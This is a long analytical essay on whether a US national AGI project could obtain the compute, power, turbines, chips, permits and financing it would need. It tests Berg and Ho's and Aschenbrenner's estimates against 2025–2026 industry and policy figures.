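Berg and Ho argued that 7.4 GW would fit within the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, and that about 10 GW of generation in one small region has precedents. An 18.5 GW site would exceed both figures. If the project could get only the 8.8 GW, it could run nearly 13 million H100-equivalents and complete a training run of about 9 × 10²⁸ operations, still about 175 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At fourfold annual growth, the shortfall would delay the project by about six months. Their main conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, but power becomes a serious constraint on a single site.

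The project could avoid this by training across several sites. Aschenbrenner called distributed training a key uncertainty, because finding power for a hundred smaller sites would be far easier than finding it all in one place. New capacity is being built across many sites. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction at 40 campuses, all due in 2027. Developers have linked separate campuses into single training clusters, but so far these have been smaller than the largest clusters.

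### The gain from pooling alone

A government could also merge the companies' existing compute instead of building more. Berg and Ho estimated that this would give a national project four to five times as much compute as the largest developer had. They assumed that the project would devote the same share of its compute to its biggest training run as that developer did, so the run would also be four to five times larger. The largest training runs already grow by about that much each year, so pooling would provide about one year's growth.

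Newer figures make the gain slightly smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many H100-equivalents each of the five largest American developers used in December 2025:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1 million
- SpaceXAI: 615,000

Together they had 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's total, which is worth nine to eleven months. The ranges are wide (DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), but no plausible combination of values changes the result much.

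The government could go further and take over all the chips that the five big cloud and technology companies own. At the end of 2025 these came to about 14 million H100-equivalents, eight times OpenAI's share, and worth 16 to 18 months. But many of them serve cloud customers or select the posts and adverts that people see on Google's and Meta's services. The laboratories' own chips are also in use. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to answer users, so a project would have to switch ChatGPT off to use all of it for research.

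Pooling gives a project this advantage only once, and the advantage may shrink if the government waits, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies' combined share of the world's compute grows from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years. If each held 40 percent, merging all the world's compute would give either company only 2.5 times what it had before.

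### War, prices and trial runs

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the possible effects of a war over Taiwan, whose factories make Nvidia's chips. Such a war might lead a government to start the project, but it could also cut off the chip supply. They add that the war might make the government try harder, but effort would not replace the factories in time for a training run in 2027.

They also ignore the project's effect on prices. A buyer who wants $244 billion of chips a year on top of existing demand will pay more for them or take them from other American buyers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30 percent that year, and thought that OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases were the most likely cause. If the project had to pay 30 percent more than Berg and Ho assumed, their estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁹ would fall to 9 × 10²⁸.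 A project that took over existing chips would avoid the market, but the chips' owners would want compensation.

Development time is harder to shorten with money. Before a developer commits thousands of chips for months, it tests its methods in a series of smaller runs, and each has to finish before the next can use its results. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, took more time and work than expected. The project they describe would increase the size of the largest run by a factor of several hundred in two and a half years. The industry would normally increase it by a factor of 30 to 60 in that time, with a chance to find problems at each stage.

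### One large run or many AI researchers

The calculation also assumes that every chip works on a single run for 100 days, leaving none for experiments. But Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. Aschenbrenner likewise counts trial runs, failed runs and other models among the uses of a cluster. With the 27 million H100-equivalents of the second route, a project could do one run of 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations, or about 8,800 experiments the size of GPT-4's training run.

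Aschenbrenner thinks $100 billion of hardware or less will likely be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar cluster of 2030, the largest in his table, may be used to train and run superintelligence. Between the two, he expects the important step to be a hundred million copies of an AGI doing AI research. If 27 million H100-equivalents had to run that many copies, each would have about a quarter of an H100, and no compute would be left for experiments. The project would have to choose between running more copies and giving each one more compute to work with.

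For running copies of a finished model, the total stock of chips matters more than the size of the largest cluster. The copies can work on separate problems in different states, unlike the chips in a training run. A project that already had a model capable of doing research could therefore use the pooled compute where it already was, without first finding 18.5 GW for a single site. A project that still had to train such a model would need the large cluster first if the training required far more compute than any company has.

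## Power, sites and chips for building at home

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that a company might wait a year for AI chips but much longer for power, land and permits. He thought power was probably the biggest constraint. A new gigawatt-sized nuclear plant takes a decade to build. American electricity generation had grown barely 5 percent in ten years, so there was little spare capacity, and existing customers had tied up much of the supply in long contracts. He wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts.

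Demand has kept growing since then. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checks the essay's forecasts, reports, citing S&P Global, that data centres' use of grid power grew by 22 percent in 2025.

### Gas for 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner proposed using natural gas for power. In 2024 the Marcellus and Utica shales, around Pennsylvania, produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He calculated that this would run just under 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine.

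That gas already had buyers, so he worked out how much new drilling his 100 GW cluster of 2030 would need. A new well yields about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, and a rig drills about three wells a month. He put the plants at just under $1,000 per kilowatt. His figures need some correction even on his own assumptions:

| | Aschenbrenner | Recalculated for combined-cycle plants |
|---|---|---|
| New wells | 1,200 | 1,440 |
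| Drilling time with 40 rigs | 10 months | 12 months |
| Replacement wells per month | 2 | 22 |
| Cost of the power plants | $100 billion | $100 billion |

His 1,200 wells would produce 12 billion cubic feet a day, enough for only 83 GW. His estimate of the drilling needed to replace depleted wells is further off. He assumed that a well yields 20 billion cubic feet over its life, but the cluster would burn about 440 billion every month. Replacing wells that fast would take seven or eight rigs, not the one he allowed for, and more in the early years because output from shale wells falls fastest at first. The ordinary generators he mentions as a quicker option would need 2,400 wells.

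None of this weakens his argument much. The Marcellus had about 40 working rigs when he wrote and about 80 in 2019, so the industry could drill the wells. The cluster may also need much less power than he thought. At the efficiency planned for OpenAI's New Mexico site, it would draw 40 to 50 GW, including cooling.

### Turbines and transformers

Aschenbrenner expected turbines to be harder to get than gas, but still thought a combined-cycle plant would take about two years. A buyer now waits longer than that for the turbine alone. In *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026), the three largest makers reported these figures in August:

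| Maker | Backlog | Production | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW a year, with plans for 30 GW in 2030 | Deliveries in 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15 to 16 GW this year | About three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32 to 35 GW | Doubling from its 2024 level | |

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog, which includes reservations as well as firm orders, has nearly doubled to 116 GW since September 2025, when the company reported 62 GW (GE Vernova, 2025). *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company was taking reservations for 2031 by July. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives waits of up to six years for the largest turbines.

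A hundred gigawatts of turbines is nearly three years of GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's combined production, and that production is already sold. A government that ordered turbines today would get few of them before 2031, a year after Aschenbrenner's cluster was supposed to be running. To meet his date, it would have to use turbines that others have ordered. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* puts planned American gas plants at more than 250 GW, so there are plenty of these turbines, but many are for utilities that need them to supply other customers.

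The gas turbine shortage may be easing. POWER's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) reports that Ansaldo is again competing for American orders. Martucci's *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (2026) reports that GE Vernova's chief executive told investors in October that turbine orders and reservations had slowed. Fewer new orders would shorten the queue for later buyers but would not speed up a project that needs power by 2030.

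Gas plants probably also cost more than Aschenbrenner assumed, since GE Vernova reports "strong pricing" for its gas equipment. At twice his price, the plants would cost $200 billion, a fifth of the price of his trillion-dollar cluster. For a project that size, a delay in getting power would be a bigger problem than a higher price. This weakens his preference for gas, which he chose largely for speed. Solar panels with batteries, which he considered possible but harder, don't need turbines.

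All of these power sources need transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use. SAFE, a group that campaigns for American energy security, says that large transformers take years to arrive and that the United States relies on foreign suppliers, which raises concerns about tampering. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reports that federal officials see equipment shortages and long waits as limits on expanding the grid.

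Manufacturers of grid equipment are expanding too. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). But GE Vernova's backlog of grid and other electrical equipment grew by 60 percent to $42.2 billion (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). A cluster with its own power plant could run without new long-distance lines, but it would still need transformers and switchgear on site.

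### Federal land and faster permits

Aschenbrenner called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments, environmental reviews, utility regulation and the rules for transmission lines, and wanted the government to remove these obstacles. He was partly wrong, because builders were also waiting for turbines, which no change in the law would have produced. Permits still matter for builders who have equipment on order.

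President Biden's order of January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The order aimed to finish the permits by the end of 2025 and have the data centres running by the end of 2027. Companies would pay for the infrastructure and match it with new clean power. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured and permanently stored at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, which ruled out the plants in Aschenbrenner's estimate.

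President Trump revoked that order six months later. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), objected to its "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the power plants, lines and factories that supply them. It drops the clean-power condition and names gas turbines and coal equipment among the things it supports. Its main measures are:

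- Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for qualifying projects.
- New exemptions from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions.
- Leases on military bases and sites on other federal land.
- Faster decisions on air, water and endangered-species permits, including one consultation to cover ten years of common construction work.

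The order suits private builders better than a national project. It presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost gives the government no substantial control, so the aid does not trigger a NEPA review. If the government paid for most of a cluster and directed its use, that presumption would not apply, and the project would need one of the new exemptions or a change in the law to avoid a review.

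Before a large customer can connect to the grid, the utility or grid operator studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load, and someone has to pay for any upgrades. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate most sales to customers. To shorten the connection process, Biden's order favoured sites near lines with spare capacity, or near planned power plants that had a connection agreement but no buyer for their power. Trump's order makes lines and substations eligible for financial support and faster permits but does not change the connection rules. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to go further by reforming FERC and overriding utility regulation.

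### Priority orders

The US government could use priority ratings under Title I of the Defense Production Act to move up the queue for turbines. Title I also lets it allocate supplies, and Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. Priority orders work faster than expanding production, but they take equipment from other customers.

The administration has taken steps under both. A March 2026 executive order let the Department of Energy allocate contracts for energy needs directly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis *Trump's DPA Play*. On 20 April the president issued five determinations under the third title, covering the grid, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum. The grid determination (Federal Register, 2026) names transformers, transmission lines, substations and circuit breakers as essential to national defence. The law firm Pillsbury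 says the department can now offer grants, loans and purchase commitments in these sectors. The determinations do not require companies to do anything, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*.

None of these measures created an AGI project, though they could help one. FAS compares the April determinations to a set that President Biden issued in June 2022, which also covered transformers. Transformers were still scarce four years later, so a determination alone does not guarantee supply.

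Priority orders also apply only to domestic factories. The United States can order GE Vernova's factory in South Carolina to serve a data centre first, but it cannot give the same order to a factory in Germany or Japan.

Berg and Ho would go further and take electricity from existing power plants. They consider two sites with large projects already under way, Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania. By their estimate, bringing each up to 7.4 GW would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity and 6 percent of Pennsylvania's, and local people would barely notice. For the 18.5 GW that their chips would more plausibly need, the same method gives about 10 percent of Texas's capacity and 29 percent of Pennsylvania's, which people would notice. The legal basis is also doubtful. Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953, so the government would have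 to rely on a broad reading of its power to allocate supplies.

### Neighbours and electricity bills

Much of the gas that Aschenbrenner was counting on is in Pennsylvania, whose government has become less welcoming to data centres. In August 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro restricted their development by executive order after his proposal stalled in the state legislature, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*. Aschenbrenner had expected America to build well "at least in red states", meaning Republican ones, but Pennsylvania has a Democratic governor.

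Electricity prices are one reason people oppose data centres. When demand grows faster than supply, everyone who buys from the same market pays more. A utility may also build power plants and lines for a data centre and spread the cost over all its customers. Those customers keep paying even if the data centre closes or uses less power than its operator promised.

The industry replies that data centres can cover their own costs. A large customer that pays for its own connection also contributes to the grid's fixed costs, which can lower other customers' bills. Some companies are building their own supply. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 are working together on 5 GW in West Texas, and that the pipeline company Williams has committed $5 billion to turbines that serve customers directly. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for its planned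 Hyperion site in Louisiana, which would expand the state's grid by roughly 30 percent.

Private power plants address the complaint that customers are paying for someone else's power lines. They do less to hold down electricity prices, because their owners compete with utilities for gas and turbines. Neighbours may still object to the noise, the water use or the plant itself. A national project could build on a military base, where local opponents have less say, but a government order giving it priority for turbines would worsen the dispute over prices if it delayed a utility's delivery.

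### Chips, memory and packaging

Aschenbrenner expected chips to be a smaller constraint than power because chipmakers could divert capacity from other products. In 2024 AI chips probably took up less than 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. Smartphones took up close to half. He estimated that a year of TSMC's advanced output could supply the processors for his 2030 cluster.

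AI ran short of power before it ran short of chip factories because silicon in a data centre runs day and night, while the same area of silicon in a phone's processor is idle most of the time.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging had less spare capacity. The memory consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and the packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit. Both are more specialised for AI, so manufacturers could not simply switch over production lines from phones. Aschenbrenner expected them to be the main limits on chip supply in the near term, although he thought both were fairly easy to expand.

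He expected the industry's AI chips alone to require about four times TSMC's 2024 advanced capacity by 2030. A large TSMC factory cost about $20 billion and could start 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month. TSMC would need dozens of these factories, and the total cost, including memory and packaging, could exceed $1 trillion. He thought TSMC might be unwilling to spend that much, since it then forecast that AI demand would grow by only 50 percent a year.

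### Uranium and warheads

Aschenbrenner still thought it much more important to have data centres at home than chip factories. He compared foreign chip factories to uranium deposits and foreign data centres to nuclear weapons. A country that seized a data centre could copy the model weights and use the machines, while one that seized a chip factory would get neither the weights nor the chips already delivered. He feared that slow construction in America would drive clusters to the Gulf. Chip factories were also slow and expensive to build in the United States, and he preferred Japan and South Korea as sites for new ones.

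Comparing chips to uranium works for theft but less well for supply. A country can buy uranium ore from several places and store it for decades, and the Manhattan Project got much of its uranium from the Belgian Congo. But the most advanced chips come mainly from one company in Taiwan, which China claims, and a stockpile of chips soon loses value as better ones appear.

An interruption in chip deliveries would quickly hurt a growing cluster. If the stock of chips triples every year, as the world's did in 2025, two-thirds of the chips at the end of any year arrived during that year. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped deliveries, a project growing at that rate would have a third of its planned compute after one year and a ninth after two. It would keep its existing clusters and everything on them, as Aschenbrenner points out, but it could not grow.

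How much it matters to build data centres before chip factories depends on when AGI arrives. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. If AGI arrives in 2027, as Aschenbrenner expected, a factory begun when he wrote would be ready too late to help, and he was right to put data centres first. If the race continues into the 2030s, which comes first matters less, and a government has good reason to pay for both. The July 2025 executive order allows either approach, because chip factories qualify for the same federal support as data centres.

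Building chip factories in Japan and South Korea would reduce dependence on Taiwan and cost less than building them in America. But both countries are close enough to Taiwan that a war over the island could disrupt their shipping, and much of the world's high-bandwidth memory already comes from South Korea. An American factory would be safer if memory and packaging were also available outside the region. Otherwise, its processors could be unusable.

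## Paying for the clusters with public money or private capital

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay for much of this construction, appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power once officials believed that superintelligence was near. He had seen something similar in March 2020, when Congress went from doing little about Covid to appropriating more than 10 percent of GDP within a few weeks.

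By December 2026 Congress had appropriated nothing on that scale for AI. The forecast could still come true, because he expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028. But private companies have spent more than he expected in the meantime. He put worldwide investment in AI at about $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Four American companies alone now plan capital expenditure (spending on buildings, servers and other lasting assets) of more than $700 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects their forecasts:

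| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud division. Even so, Fitzgerald thinks the four together will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, the figure Aschenbrenner gave for the whole world.

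Federal spending is small compared with that of the four companies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 supports chip factories rather than clusters, and SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the act's grants at about a fifth of $280 billion, or $56 billion. The companies spent that much every 25 days in the third quarter.

### Railways, telecoms and war

Governments and private investors have both paid for projects of this scale before. Berg and Ho converted the table's Manhattan Project and Apollo figures into today's money, and Aschenbrenner converted the other historical figures.

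| Precedent | Who paid | Share of GDP | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | US government | 0.4 percent | $122 billion |
| Apollo, peak year (all of NASA) | US government | 0.8 percent | $244 billion |
| US borrowing in the Second World War | US government | Over 60 percent in total | Over $17 trillion |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | Private investors | About 40 percent in total | $11 trillion |
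| Telecoms networks, 1996–2001 | Private investors | | Nearly $1 trillion |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | Private investors | 2.4 percent | $730 billion |

The four companies are spending a share of GDP three times Apollo's peak and six times the Manhattan Project's. The British railways took an even larger share, about 4 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Private investors can therefore pay for something much bigger than Apollo if they expect a profit.

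Both private booms ended in a crash that lost many investors their money, but the railways and the optical fibre remained useful for decades. An AI crash would leave less behind. Google says about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. A government that waited for a crash to buy clusters cheaply would get good buildings and power connections, but the chips would soon be out of date.

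Aschenbrenner uses wartime borrowing to show how much a government can raise. Britain, France and Germany each borrowed more than a year's GDP during the First World War. But those countries were already fighting, while a national AGI project would need its money before any war, from a Congress that might not believe superintelligence was close. Berg and Ho avoid this difficulty by assuming ample political support.

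### Who pays, who loses and who controls

A government has options between paying for a whole cluster and paying for none of it. The main ways of financing a cluster differ in who takes the loss if it earns too little and who decides how to use it.

| Route | Who supplies the cash | Who bears the losses | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appropriation | Taxpayers and buyers of government bonds | Taxpayers | The government, if it owns the cluster |
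| Long-term government purchase contract | Private investors at first, then taxpayers as the bills arrive | Taxpayers for the capacity under contract, the owner for the rest | The owner, within the terms of the contract |
| Loan guarantee | Private lenders | Shareholders, then taxpayers | The company, within the terms of the guarantee |
| Tax relief | The company, with part of the cost coming back from the Treasury | The company and the Treasury | The company |
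| State equity | Taxpayers | Taxpayers and other shareholders | Depends on the voting rights |
| Company cash flow | The company's customers | Shareholders | The company's managers |
| Private debt | Banks, bondholders and suppliers | Shareholders, then lenders | The managers, unless they default |
| Foreign sovereign funds | A foreign government | That government | Depends on the stake and its terms |

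So far American clusters have relied mostly on the private routes.

### Company cash flow

The large technology companies could at first pay for AI out of their profits from advertising, software and cloud services, without needing a lender's permission. That money is now running short. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' combined free cash flow, which is what remains after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

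Shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in one day in October after it reported negative free cash flow. Its search business was also growing more slowly than analysts had expected, so the fall does not prove that investors have turned against data centres. Amazon told its investors that it could fund its plan and would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

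AI laboratories do not have an older business to draw on, but their revenue is growing fast. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, which would reach $100 billion if revenue grew by another 47 percent in the next quarter, as it did in the third. Aschenbrenner thought one of the big technology companies might earn that much from AI by the middle of 2026.

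According to its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this carries conditions or termination rights, and that some payments run until 2045. The remaining $682 billion is ten years of revenue at the same rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

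Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss in the quarter mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. But under a multi-year contract, Anthropic has to pay even if demand is lower than expected. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of what it has promised to spend. If its revenue stopped growing, its shareholders would lose money first, followed by the companies that had built data centres because of its promises.

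### Private debt and Stargate

A company without enough cash has to borrow, and its lenders then have a say in what it builds. OpenAI learned this with Stargate, the joint venture that President Trump announced in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The partners planned to start with $100 billion and aimed for $500 billion over four years (Fortune, 2025). Although Trump announced it, Stargate was a private venture with private money (Nover, *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*).

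More than a year later, the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls*. The partners had argued over their responsibilities. OpenAI then tried to build data centres itself, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model.

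OpenAI went back to its partners and made a separate deal with each. At a site in Milam County, Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary develops and owns the data centre, while OpenAI signs a long lease and controls the design. Oracle agreed to provide 4.5 GW at several other sites, and the two companies share the cost of delays and overruns. *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI now describes Stargate as an "umbrella" for its compute strategy. The critical newsletter Where's Your Ed At says that SoftBank had no part in the Abilene site, which many reporters call Stargate.

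OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). Oracle has to pay for construction before OpenAI pays for the compute. In November 2026, Oracle announced that it had fully funded the contract after a final $20 billion sale of debt and shares, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Part of the funding is vendor financing, in which suppliers lend a customer the price of their equipment or let it pay later. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year. If OpenAI cannot pay the $60 billion a year that the contract implies, Oracle will still owe its debts and will need another tenant.

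Meta has also arranged for partners to put up most of the money for some of its sites. They will supply about $33 billion of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas. Meta will invest the other 20 percent and pay its partners rent once the buildings open.

These arrangements have produced clusters, including the one at Abilene, but have also divided ownership among landlords, lenders, cloud companies and laboratories. A government that wanted to pool the chips, as Berg and Ho imagine, would have to deal with all of them.

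### Shares and foreign money

Laboratories can raise money by selling shares instead of borrowing. OpenAI raised $110 billion in one round earlier in 2026. In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Shareholders can't demand repayment, which makes their money safer for the company than a loan.

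Some of this capital comes from foreign governments. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among Stargate's original backers. If such an investment fails, American taxpayers lose nothing. But a foreign state may want more than a financial return, and a large stake could give a Gulf government leverage over where the next clusters are built.

The US government could buy shares too. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gave it a share of any profits but little control. At November's valuation, 10 percent of OpenAI would cost $125 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in its peak year. If the government bought the shares from existing investors, none of that money would pay for new chips.

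### Contracts and tax credits

Direct appropriation gives a government the clearest control of any public route, because the government can own the cluster. It also puts the full cost in the federal budget, where Congress has to vote for it. The other public routes have, or appear to have, lower initial costs.

In a long-term purchase contract, the government promises to rent compute for perhaps ten years, and the builder borrows against that promise. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for multiyear contracts would work this way. A reliable tenant makes borrowing much easier. When OpenAI withdrew from a planned lease at Narvik in Norway, Microsoft took it over, and one person involved in OpenAI's abandoned projects told the Financial Times that Microsoft was the better tenant because it was more creditworthy. The US government would be a better credit risk than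 either company. In return for its commitment, the government could ask for priority, security measures or limits on use, but it would have to pay for the compute even if it no longer needed it.

Tax relief gives the government much less in return. The CHIPS Act includes a 35 percent tax credit for investment in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centres, server makers and grid components such as transformers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

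Such a credit could cost as much as a national project. If it covered everything the four companies plan to spend in 2026, the Treasury would forgo about $255 billion, slightly more than the Apollo-sized annual budget that Berg and Ho considered. The real cost would be lower, because the companies also build abroad and buy things that would not qualify. The government would not own any of the chips, and it would be paying companies for a lot of construction they had already planned.

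### The dispute over a backstop

OpenAI's request for a wider tax credit became public during a row over federal guarantees. On 5 November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help finance data centres. She spoke of a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). Many people thought she was asking for a bailout in advance. She then said she had meant that the private sector and the government should each play their part in building industrial capacity.

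David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Hours later Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) contrasted this denial with his colleague's remarks. Altman said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. He also suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure if they received the profits. On 7 November officials told Bloomberg anonymously that a backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

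Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and asked the White House whether it planned to prop up AI companies with public money in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. In January she wrote to OpenAI. Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes her as supporting tax credits and loan guarantees for critical industries, but not where taxpayers take the risk while executives and investors get rich. Her letter also raises the possibility that OpenAI's debts and circular deals, in which suppliers and customers finance one another, have become a risk to the whole economy.

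In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. This is reasonable for an ordinary AI company, because a new owner could run its data centres after a bankruptcy. It is less convincing for a national AGI project. A government that had called one company's cluster essential to national security could hardly let it stand idle while creditors argued over it. Lenders would know this, and might lend as though they had a government guarantee, even though the government had neither agreed to one nor charged for it.

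A second weakness of guarantees is that the government bears the loss on a bad loan but gets little from a good one. The Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011, and lost nearly all of it. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early, in 2013. Taxpayers received little beyond the interest on that loan, while Tesla's shareholders made very large gains.

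### What a cheaper loan would save

Friar's remark made some sense, because lenders accept a lower interest rate when the government promises to repay them. Suppose a company borrows $500 billion for a cluster and repays it in equal annual payments over five years, roughly the working life of the chips. Each payment is the loan multiplied by *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁵), where *r* is the interest rate.

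| | At 8 percent | At 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | $125 billion | $112 billion |
| Total over five years | $626 billion | $562 billion |

The lower rate saves $13 billion a year. Either payment is large: $125 billion is nearly twice Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

If the company fails after two payments, it still owes $312 billion at 4 percent interest. If the chips and buildings then sell for $100 billion, a government that guaranteed the loan loses $212 billion, more than three times what the company could have saved over the full five years.

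Lenders charge the higher rate largely to cover that risk. If this kind of failure had a one in four chance of happening, a lender charging 8 percent would earn about as much on average as one lending at a safe 4 percent. At those odds, a free guarantee would shift an expected $49 billion in costs, in today's money, from the company to taxpayers without making the cluster any cheaper.

Some of the saving may be real, because private lenders also charge extra for the risk of a huge loss, which a government can spread over the whole population. The government could charge a fee for the guarantee or ask for shares. Even so, it should care more about who pays for a failure than about the difference between 8 and 4 percent when choosing between these routes.

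### What investors will not pay for

The private boom weakens the financial case for a state project. Berg and Ho noted in 2025 that their Apollo-sized budget was in line with what Nvidia's American customers would probably spend anyway. The companies have since gone well beyond it. If the government now added $244 billion a year, it would spend much of the money bidding against those companies for the same scarce chips and turbines.

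Investors can also withdraw private capital quickly. Companies build clusters because they expect customers to pay for them, and a government that relied on these clusters for national security would be exposed to a fall in the stock market. Public money could keep construction going through a slump. That would justify an emergency plan, but not a large appropriation while investors are still eager to pay.

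Security is harder to leave to investors. If a foreign spy copies a model's weights, the company loses some business, but the country may lose its lead. A company weighing only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protection. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the laboratories compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than national defence projects. Investors have reason to pay for protection against ordinary thieves and competitors, but much less reason to pay for measures against the best intelligence services, especially if those measures slow research.

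Delays for safety raise the same problem. If the company with the $500 billion loan shut its cluster for six months, the delay Aschenbrenner has in mind, it would still owe $63 billion. A more realistic pause would stop training and leave existing models running for customers. If half the cluster was doing research, the payments on the idle half would come to about $31 billion. The company might also lose customers to rivals with newer models. Competition has already cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue through price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has paused its work after accidents, but a pause as a precaution is harder to explain to lenders.

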